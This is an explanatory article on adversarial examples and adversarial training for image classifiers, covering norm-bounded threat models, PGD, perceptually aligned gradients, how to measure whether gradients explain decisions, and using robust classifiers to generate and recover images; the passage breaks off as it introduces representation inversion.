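# Perceptually aligned gradients and human-like features from adversarial training

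## Adversarial examples, norm bounds and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Adversarial training trains such a network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Researchers developed it mainly as a defence against attackers, but the resulting networks also have an unintended property called perceptually aligned gradients. The pixel changes that would most affect the output of such a network resemble the edges and parts of objects, whereas those for an ordinary network look like noise. Changing a picture far enough in this way can turn it into a recognisable picture of something else.

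### How a tiny change flips an answer

Mądry's lecture slides *Machine Learning* show a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a noise-like pattern multiplied by 0.005 produces an image that still looks like a pig to people, but the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs adversarial examples. They took correctly classified images and searched numerically for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The search succeeded on every image they tried. For AlexNet, a leading network of the time, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise that made the digits barely readable to people still left about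 half of them correctly classified, while designed changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to explain how small changes to an input can have a large effect. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are $n$ input values, the weights have average size $m$, and an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker raises every value whose weight is positive and lowers every value whose weight is negative. These changes all push the total in the same direction, so it shifts by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values (red, green and blue for each pixel), so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the total shifts by about $1{,}050m$. Changes of the same size in random directions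 mostly cancel, and if the weights are all about equally large, the typical shift is less than $3m$.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for many tiny changes to add up in the same way. A change with $\epsilon = 0.007$ altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) weakens the assumption of near-linearity, because it reports that networks bend more along the direction of attack than along random directions. The argument therefore explains how tiny changes can add up, but it is a less reliable account of what real networks do near a given image.

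*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. A spam email written to evade a filter qualifies. Most research on images uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly altered copy of a correctly classified image.

### Saying how small is small

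Testing a defence requires a definition of "slightly altered". This definition is part of the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want any error or one particular wrong answer. In a white-box threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. In a black-box threat model, the attacker can at most send the network inputs and observe its outputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

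Image research usually limits the attacker to changes of size at most $\epsilon$ (epsilon), measured by an $L_p$ norm. The two most common are the $L_2$ norm and the $L_\infty$ norm ("L-infinity"). The $L_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker alters three values by 3, 4 and 0, the change has an $L_2$ norm of 5 and an $L_\infty$ norm of 4. All the images within distance $\epsilon$ of the original make up a ball around it, although the $L_\infty$ ball is shaped like a box because each value has its own separate interval.

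A common limit is an $L_\infty$ norm of 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The limit therefore lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 of those 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

An $L_2$ limit applies to the combined size of all the changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates that a radius of 1.0 on the rescaled image would let an attacker change one pixel by 255 steps, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. The two kinds of limit are not interchangeable. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, moving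 all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, well beyond the limit of 0.5 that is usual for $L_2$ attacks on these images.

Under a given threat model, a classifier has two accuracy scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker alters each image within the allowed limit. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports both scores for a Swin Transformer, a modern vision network, on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes. After ordinary training, the network had a clean accuracy of 84.8%, but its robust accuracy was zero under attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255.

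Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy, because nobody can try every change in the ball. Testers run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly, so the figure is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. Many groups now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to keep their figures comparable.

### The input gradient

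Attackers find harmful changes using gradients, which are also used to train the network. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $L(\theta, x, y)$ the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

Ordinary training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, $\nabla_\theta L$, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, while the image stays fixed. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the derivative with respect to each pixel value, $\nabla_x L$, which is called the input gradient. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Some researchers differentiate the score of one class instead of the loss. Either gradient takes a similar amount of computation with backpropagation, the standard method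 for computing derivatives in a neural network.

The input gradient has one number for each pixel value, so it has the shape of an image and can be displayed as one. The weight gradient has no such natural picture, because it has one entry for each weight, possibly millions in all, and in training it is usually an average over a batch of images.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the input gradient into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It moves each input value by the full $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

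### One step of adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on the products of this attack. The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the aim as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

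Adversarial training consists of two nested problems. The inner problem, the attack, is to find the change $\delta$ within the ball that makes the loss on a given image as large as possible. The outer problem, training, is to choose weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over images and their labels.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each PGD step moves the image a short way along the sign of the input gradient and then pulls it back into the ball if it has left:

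$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the image back onto the ball. Despite its name, projected gradient descent performs gradient ascent on the loss when used as an attack.

For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2. If one red value in a training image is 120, the attack can move it anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random point within these limits, so the value may start at 125. Backpropagation then gives the input gradient. If the gradient entry for this value is positive, the value rises to 127. If the entry is positive again, the value would rise to 129, which is outside the limits, so the projection sets it back to 128. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, each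 according to the sign of its own gradient entry. The attack stops after seven steps.

The weights change only after the attack is finished. The training program feeds the attacked image to the network with its original, correct label, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and makes an ordinary update before moving to the next batch. When the same image comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point and targets the updated network.

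PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but there is decent evidence that other gradient-based attackers will not do much better. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many different end points with nearly the same loss, though they conceded that isolated, worse points could exist. Training against a weak attack is risky. When they trained a network against the one-step method with a large $\epsilon$, it learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD failed differently, learning to give the same answer for every image.

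Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. These results show how much measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack.

Randomized smoothing and input-gradient penalties can also make a classifier more robust. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most frequent answer, together with an $L_2$ radius within which, with high probability, no change to the image can alter that answer. Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for this method. An input-gradient penalty adds the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss, so that the loss changes less when the pixels change slightly. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) revived this penalty from a 1992 method called double backpropagation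 in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*.

### The price

Each PGD step adds one forward and one backward pass to the two passes of an ordinary update. Training with three PGD steps therefore takes eight passes per batch, and the seven-step recipe takes 16. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that three-step training ran about 3.9 times as long as standard training. Their own input-gradient penalty needed five passes and came fairly close to adversarial training, with 51.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet against 56.1%.

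Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. With standard training, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues would have reached 95.2% accuracy, about eight points more than it did. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with standard models of the same or similar architecture, and found that robust models still lose accuracy on clean images. The average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points for $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 to 17.5 points for $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-100, a similar but harder dataset with 100 classes. About half of these comparisons use a related architecture as a stand-in; with exact matches alone, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the $L_\infty$ group has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, while the best standard model reaches 99.5% on clean images.

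Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce, most visibly on MNIST. As the training set grew, this advantage shrank and then reversed. They also proved that high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy on one constructed task.

### Why security, and why norm balls

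Spammers and malware writers were evading automatic filters long before anyone attacked a deep network with invisible noise. When Szegedy and colleagues published their finding about such noise, classifiers were about to enter cars, face recognition and malware detection, so it was natural to ask what an attacker could do with it. Mądry and colleagues gave these uses as their reason for wanting resistant networks. Gilmer and colleagues point out, however, that the original finding had no security motive. Carlini and colleagues say such attacks are also worth studying to learn how a system behaves in the worst case and to measure how far machine vision still is from human vision.

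The small norm ball served all of these purposes, largely because it is convenient. One number states the rule. Scoring is automatic as well, since an image very close to a picture of a dog can keep the label "dog" without anyone having to look at it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, one of whom is Goodfellow, the 2014 paper meant the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution would, with luck, carry over to harder ones. (They could find no real attack that required an indistinguishable change.)

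The automatic label is based on the expectation that people will not notice changes this small, or at least will not change their answer because of them. This is mostly true. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 model with 73.7% robust accuracy, a record at the time. In the paper's human test, people also misclassified many of the attacked images that had fooled the model, so some of those images evidently no longer matched their labels.

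The same expectation suggests why adversarial training might do more than defend against attacks. A network trained not to respond to changes that people ignore may have to rely on the features people use, and Tsipras and colleagues offered this as the reason for what they called the "unexpected benefits" of robustness. It is still unclear how real those benefits are and whether this explains them. If they are real, it is also unclear whether they justify the years of work on norm-bounded attacks, or whether researchers learned more from that work about what networks represent than about how to secure them.

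## Input gradients that people can read

The best-known of these benefits is an input gradient that people can read. When displayed as a picture, a standard network's gradient looks like static, but a robust network's gradient shows parts of the photographed object.

### Two demonstrations

Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with related classes merged into a few broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". They used PGD training for the robust networks, with $L_\infty$ limits for some and $L_2$ limits for others. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the $L_\infty$ limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 (little more than one step on the 0-to-255 scale) for Restricted ImageNet. The corresponding $L_2$ limits were 1.5, 0.314 and 1.

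They then displayed the loss gradients of test images with almost no processing. For colour images, they clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the result to the displayable range. For MNIST, they showed positive entries in blue and negative ones in red. Until then, researchers had needed much more elaborate techniques to get recognisable patterns from the gradients of standard networks. The gradients of the robust networks followed edges and other features that people would pick out, while those of the standard networks had no coherent pattern. The paper includes gradients for ten randomly chosen images, so the effect does not depend on a few favourable examples. But Tsipras and colleagues did not quantify how closely the gradients matched the features people would pick out, and they called the experiments exploratory.

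A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. To see what following the gradients further does to an image, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with limits that were mostly far above those used in training. The $L_2$ limits were 4 for MNIST, 4.7 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for Restricted ImageNet, or about 3, 15 and 40 times the training values. An $L_2$ length of 40, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each colour value by about a tenth of its range. The $L_\infty$ limits were 8 times the training value for CIFAR-10 and 50 times for Restricted ImageNet. For MNIST, the $L_\infty$ limit was the training value, 0.3, which already allows visible changes.

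The attack maximized the loss without targeting a particular class. Even so, the images it produced from robust networks often looked like examples of a different class, while those from standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original. Blending an original image with its attacked version also gave plausible pictures in between.

This second test helps to rule out the possibility that adversarial training only appears to make models robust. Some defences appear to work only because they make the gradient useless to an attacker, while the underlying weakness remains. If adversarial training did the same, following the gradient should not change the image in any meaningful way. Instead, it produces images that people, too, would put in another class.

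Ross and Doshi-Velez had seen something similar a year earlier on simpler images, using their input-gradient penalty. They turned handwritten zeros and ones into every other digit with an attack that changes a few pixels at a time to raise the probability of a chosen class. On networks trained with the penalty, many of the results strongly resembled the target digit. Accuracy was a poor measure in these cases because a convincing 7 counted as an error if the image had started as a 1. They ran a pilot study with 11 people and reported that people found the mistakes of these networks more legitimate than the mistakes of the other networks.

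They also objected to smoothing noisy gradients, which was the usual remedy. If a network really is sensitive to background pixels, a smoothed map hides that sensitivity. On this view, the noise in a standard network's gradient accurately shows what the network is sensitive to, and the problem lies in the network.

### Three effects under one name

The term "perceptually aligned gradients" comes from Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They used it for the way an image comes to resemble a class when one repeatedly follows the gradient of that class's score. Later researchers used the same words for other things. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish three effects:

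- **Highlighting.** At a given image, the large entries of the gradient fall on features that matter to people, and on the object more than on distracting surroundings.
- **Generation.** Following the gradient for many steps adds features of a chosen class to the image, which makes a robust classifier a crude image generator.
- **Sharp smoothed maps.** SmoothGrad, a technique that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, gives a clearer picture than the single gradient of a standard network.

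Evidence for one effect is not necessarily evidence for another. Highlighting concerns the gradient at one natural image, while generation depends on the gradients at hundreds of successive images, most of them unlike anything in the training set.

If randomized smoothing averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of an input, the gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients over the same copies. A SmoothGrad map of a standard network therefore estimates the input gradient of the smoothed classifier, while the original network's own gradient remains as noisy as before.

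### How general the effect is

Kaur and colleagues asked whether readable gradients were unique to adversarial training. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise, but no adversarial examples, and turned it into a robust classifier by randomized smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

For each starting image, they chose a target class and ran 300 PGD steps within an $L_2$ distance of 40. At each step they drew 20 noisy copies of the image and averaged the gradients of the target class's logit, which is the raw score the network gives that class before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final images resembled the target class about as clearly as those from an adversarially trained network, whereas an ordinary network gave a grainy version of the starting image.

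When the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, the attack tended to produce a single coherent object, while at 0.25 it scattered fragments of the class across the image. More noise makes a smoothed classifier more robust and less accurate, so in this case picture quality rose with robustness. But when Kaur and colleagues tried a base network trained by a method that gives much higher guaranteed robustness, they saw no large difference in the images. They made all these judgements by eye.

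In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) asked how little robustness a model needs to have perceptually aligned gradients. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with four $L_\infty$ perturbation limits and attacked each version with ten PGD steps.

| Training limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
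|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

All four adversarially trained versions had gradients that followed the image, including the one trained with a limit of 1/255. When Aggarwal and colleagues attacked them with a limit of 32/255, the images often turned into other classes, such as a cat into a dog, a frog into a deer and a truck into a car. The version trained at 1/255 loses no clean accuracy but has almost no resistance to the standard attack at 8/255. Readable gradients therefore appear at a much smaller training limit than useful robustness requires, and with much less loss of clean accuracy. This makes them poor evidence that a network can resist anything but the smallest changes.

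Weak adversarial training also had practical uses. Aggarwal and colleagues used networks trained only on species labels to draw boxes around birds in photographs, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by more than half. A standard ResNet-50 drew a correct box on 60.4% of images. Of three adversarially trained versions, the one with the weakest adversarial training did so on 77.9%, and stronger training reduced the figure to 69.9%. The version that drew the most correct boxes identified the species correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the standard network.

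In another experiment, networks trained on photographs of house numbers were tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Accuracy rose from 54.0% with standard training to 76.0% with adversarial training at a perturbation limit of 1/255, peaked at 77.3% with 4/255 and fell to 69.3% with 8/255. Training with a small amount of random noise did nearly as well, at 74.7%, so this gain does not depend on adversarial examples.

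The effect also appears outside ordinary classification. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) describes a way to train a robust representation on CIFAR-10 by preserving information about the input. The representation's gradients look less noisy and more like the original images.

Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, tested networks that label every pixel of an image. The test blanked out a 100-by-100-pixel square, then used the gradient to fill it in so that the network's output would match the correct labelling of the whole image. A standard network filled the gap with fine, repetitive patterns. Two adversarially trained networks usually filled it with plausible colours and shapes, in one case adding a rudder to a half-hidden aircraft. They failed on faces,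 and one of them could draw a car's right headlight but not its left.

A fourth network combined a robust classifier's early and middle layers with a final part trained normally. It did better than the standard network but could not fill the gap convincingly, which suggests that robustness in part of a network is not enough. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because limited computing power kept the adversarial training short. The larger robust network labelled 82% of pixels correctly, probably by labelling most of each picture as background. On a measure that weights all classes equally, it scored only 6.8%, against 60.5% for the standard network.

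### How to measure alignment

Most of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures, usually the researchers themselves. Looking is a reasonable way to discover such an effect, but it cannot rank two networks whose gradients both look fairly good. It can also mislead. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) recounts earlier tests in which several popular explanation methods gave attractive maps that changed little when researchers randomised the network's weights or its training labels, so such maps can tell a viewer little about the network. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review enthusiastic about robust networks, still treated their closeness to human intuition as unconfirmed.

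Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the eye with a formula. Let $x$ be the image and $\Psi$ the score of the class the network predicts. Their alignment is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla_x \Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla_x \Psi(x)\|}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying each pixel value by the matching gradient entry and adding up the products. Dividing by the gradient's length makes the result depend only on the gradient's direction. The result is large when the gradient, seen as a picture, resembles the image.

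The formula comes from a linear classifier, for which alignment and robustness are the same quantity. The classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of $\langle x, z\rangle$, where $z$ is a fixed list of weights, so the gradient of its score is $z$ for every image. The shortest way to flip the sign is to move the image along $z$ by a distance of $|\langle x, z\rangle| / \|z\|$, which is exactly the alignment. Suppose an image has only two values, 3 and 4. If the weights are 1 and 0, the attacker only has to reduce the 3 to 0, and the alignment is 3. If the weights are 3 and 4, the gradient is identical to the image. The attacker must then move the image by 5, its full length, and no other weights would force a longer move.

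Deep networks are not linear, so Etmann and colleagues checked the relation by experiment. They trained 16 networks for MNIST and seven for ImageNet with an input-gradient penalty of varying strength, and measured how large a change it took to fool each one. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. On MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

For individual images the relation was much weaker. On MNIST, images with high alignment were also hard to attack, but on ImageNet, Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation in any of their networks. They attributed this to the greater non-linearity that a harder task requires. A clear gradient for one photograph therefore doesn't indicate that the network's prediction for it is hard to change.

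The measure has limitations, some of which Etmann and colleagues point out. The black parts of an MNIST image have the value zero, so they add nothing to the sum. A gradient that correctly marks a missing stroke, such as the gap that separates a 3 from an 8, therefore doesn't score higher for it. The result also depends on the colour space and on how pixel values are normalised. Because the formula ignores the sign, a gradient that looks like a photographic negative scores as well as one that looks like the photograph. The formula also compares the gradient with the whole image, so a gradient that traced the background faithfully would score well too.

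Srinivas and colleagues instead compared a network's gradient with the score estimated from a diffusion model, a program that generates images by removing noise step by step. The score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. It stood in for the gradient of the best possible classifier, which nobody has. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the diffusion model's cleaned-up version of an image $x$ with noise level $\sigma$, the estimated score is $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$. They used LPIPS to measure how similar the score and the network's gradient look, by comparing the activations the two pictures cause in AlexNet.

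On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose as training made the networks more robust, peaked at a moderate level of robustness and then fell. The same happened with three different training methods. On a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, very strong adversarial training also reduced the similarity and the accuracy.

The score is only a stand-in for the gradient of an ideal classifier. For a class $y$, the two are related by

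$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The left side is the gradient of the ideal classifier, and the first term on the right is the score for that class. The last term covers whatever makes an image more probable regardless of its class, such as a realistic background. An ideal classifier does not use this information, but a gradient must include it to match the score perfectly. The similarity measure, LPIPS, is also computed by a neural network. It generally agrees well with human judgement, but no person judged these particular gradients.

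### Whether a readable gradient explains the decision

Doctors and engineers who want to know why a network gave an answer often look at a map of the pixels with the largest gradient entries. The map is useful only if those pixels matter more to the answer than the other pixels do. Shah and colleagues devised a test of this assumption that does not depend on how the map looks.

They rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient entries and make two copies of the dataset. One copy keeps only the top-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. The other keeps only the bottom 10%. They train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means the large entries fall on informative pixels. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative difference means the ranking is worse than random.

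For standard networks, only one of the four datasets, the house-number photographs, gave clearly positive differences. On Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the gradients did no better than a random ranking in most settings. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the differences were negative whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that a new network could learn more from the pixels with the smallest gradient entries than from those with the largest.

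Robust networks gave positive differences on all four datasets, and the differences grew with the training limit. This does not quite match Srinivas and colleagues' finding that similarity to the score rose and then fell. The two groups may have covered different ranges of robustness, or a gradient may still highlight informative pixels after it stops looking natural.

The test shows which pixels carry information about the label, but the original network may not have used that information. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the location of the class information is known. Each image has two squares stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the pattern changed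 almost none of their predictions, so they were relying on the digit.

The standard networks' gradients nevertheless marked both squares, while the robust networks' gradients marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradients also marked places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They tested this by always putting the digit on top, and the standard networks' gradients then marked only the digit.

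In a smaller example, each input has ten numbers, and the class depends on a signal in one of the first five positions. The other positions contain zeros. A standard network with one hidden layer classified every such input correctly, but its gradient was equally large at all of the first five positions. Shah and colleagues proved that an idealised, infinitely wide network of this kind can behave the same way. The gradient is accurate, because a small change at an empty position does shift the output, as if a little of the signal had appeared there. But it does not show which position determined the output. After adversarial training, the same network had a large gradient only at the position with the signal. This may be because adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes, but Shah and colleagues left the exact mechanism open.

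This is good evidence that robust gradients are more faithful than standard ones. It does not make them trustworthy in general, because of an argument by Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 7 and 6. One can therefore add any function $g(x)$ to all the logits of a network without changing a single prediction:

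$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla_x \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla_x f_i(x) + \nabla_x g(x)$$

The gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla_x g$, which can be anything. For example, let $g$ be the dot product of the input image and a picture of a cat, multiplied by a large constant. Every logit gradient for every image will then look like that cat. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a trick of this kind on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. In the altered network, a heatmap meant to show the position of a football pointed to the upper left corner. Heatmaps computed from the final probabilities did not change.

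The trick also works on a robust network. It leaves the probabilities unchanged for every possible input, so robust accuracy doesn't change either. Robustness therefore cannot guarantee readable logit gradients, and a readable map from a network that someone else supplied is weak evidence of how that network works.

How much this undermines the earlier findings depends on which gradient the researchers used. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so the change doesn't affect its gradient. Tsipras and colleagues displayed loss gradients. Shah and colleagues used logits but got the same results with the loss. The images of Kaur and colleagues and the main alignment measure of Etmann and colleagues depend on single logits. Etmann and colleagues also computed a version of their measure from the difference between two class scores, in which $g$ cancels out, and it behaved much like the original.

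Loss gradients are not completely reliable either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that two networks with nearly the same loss can have very different loss gradients. Adding a very fine ripple to the loss can change its gradient greatly while hardly changing its value.

It is puzzling that the gradients of trained networks have any structure if gradients can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier unintentionally learns a rough model of what the images in each class look like, and that its logit gradients come from this model. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, gradients became clearer when training brought the model closer to the real images and less clear when training pushed it away. They conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect to bringing the model closer. If so, a dog's face in the gradient may show what dogs in the training data look like, even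 when other features determined the network's output.

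## Generating and recovering images through a robust network

If the logit gradients of a robust network come from a rough model of each class, changing an image far enough along the gradient for a class should produce a picture of that class. Several groups have used robust classifiers this way to make new images and to recover an image from the numbers a network computes from it.

### One procedure with two objectives

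Both uses are gradient descent on the pixels. The network's weights stay fixed, and each step changes the image slightly to lower an objective $J$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x^t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^t)\|_2}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the length of a step, and $\Pi$ pulls the image back if it moves too far from its starting point, as in PGD. To generate an image of class $y$, one sets $J$ to the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ for that class. To recover a target image $x^*$, one sets $J$ to the distance $\|R(x) - R(x^*)\|_2$, where $R(x)$ is the representation of $x$, the list of activations just before the final classifier. This second use is called representation inversion.

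A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these activations, while a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. Many different images therefore share nearly the same representation, so inversion cannot simply run the calculation backwards. The result depends on which of these images gradient descent reaches.

### Generating images from a class score

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a separate, ordinary ResNet-50 for each dataset against $L_2$ attacks, with perturbations limited to a size of 3 for ImageNet. They did not tune the training settings or add any component for generating images.

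Gradient descent gives the same picture every time it starts from the same image, so the variety has to come from the start. For each class, Santurkar and colleagues computed the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the pixel values in its training images and drew a random image from the matching Gaussian distribution:

$$x^0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

Such an image has roughly the colours and coarse layout of its class, but little more. The covariance matrix for full-size ImageNet images would have more than 22 billion entries, but Santurkar and colleagues worked with images shrunk by a factor of four and enlarged the result. They then took 60 steps of length 1 towards the chosen class, staying within an $L_2$ distance of 40 of the starting image. The randomly selected samples they show are varied and mostly recognisable, although the network classified only 45% of ImageNet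 photographs correctly.

Small changes to the objective adapt the same network to other tasks. To fill in a damaged region, known as inpainting, Santurkar and colleagues raised the score of the image's class while penalising changes elsewhere:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\,\|(x - x')\odot(1-m)\|_2$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for damaged pixels and 0 for the others, $\odot$ multiplies the values pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the test, the damaged area was a 60-by-60-pixel square filled with the image's average colour. Many repaired images closely resembled the originals. Some failures were plausible but differed from the original, and others were plainly wrong.

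For image translation, they trained a robust classifier to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as horses and zebras, and then altered a horse photograph to raise its zebra score. This method needs no matched pairs of photographs, but it depends on what the classifier has learned. A version trained with an $L_\infty$ limit apparently associated horses with blue sky, and it could not turn a zebra into a horse.

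Super-resolution means adding detail to a small image. Santurkar and colleagues enlarged the image crudely, then made small changes to raise the robust network's score for its class. The results looked much sharper than those of bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge images, but were only slightly closer to the true photographs. On images shrunk eightfold, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel-by-pixel accuracy, was 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for interpolation. The squared error was therefore only about 5% lower, so most of the added sharpness came from plausible but invented detail.

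### How good the generated images were

Researchers mostly compare image generators using two automatic scores, both of which rely on Inception, a standard ImageNet classifier. The Inception Score is high when Inception labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) fits one Gaussian to Inception's activations for generated images and another to its activations for real images, then measures the distance between the two Gaussians, so lower is better.

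On ImageNet, the robust classifier had an Inception Score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, the leading generator of the time. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a second network that tries to distinguish its images from real ones. BigGAN had the better FID (lower is better), at 7.4 against 36.0 for the classifier. It also had the higher Inception Score on CIFAR-10, at 9.22 against 7.5.

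Santurkar and colleagues gave a convincing reason for the mismatch on ImageNet. Their images are essentially adversarial examples, made by increasing a class score, and adversarial examples made for one network often work on others. Inception may therefore label them with more confidence than their realism justifies. FID is the better guide here, and by that measure the robust classifier was well behind the best dedicated generator. Still, it was an achievement for a classifier to generate such images with no training for the task.

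### Recovering an image from its representation

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied the second objective to standard and robust ResNet-50 networks. They changed one photograph until its representation matched that of another.

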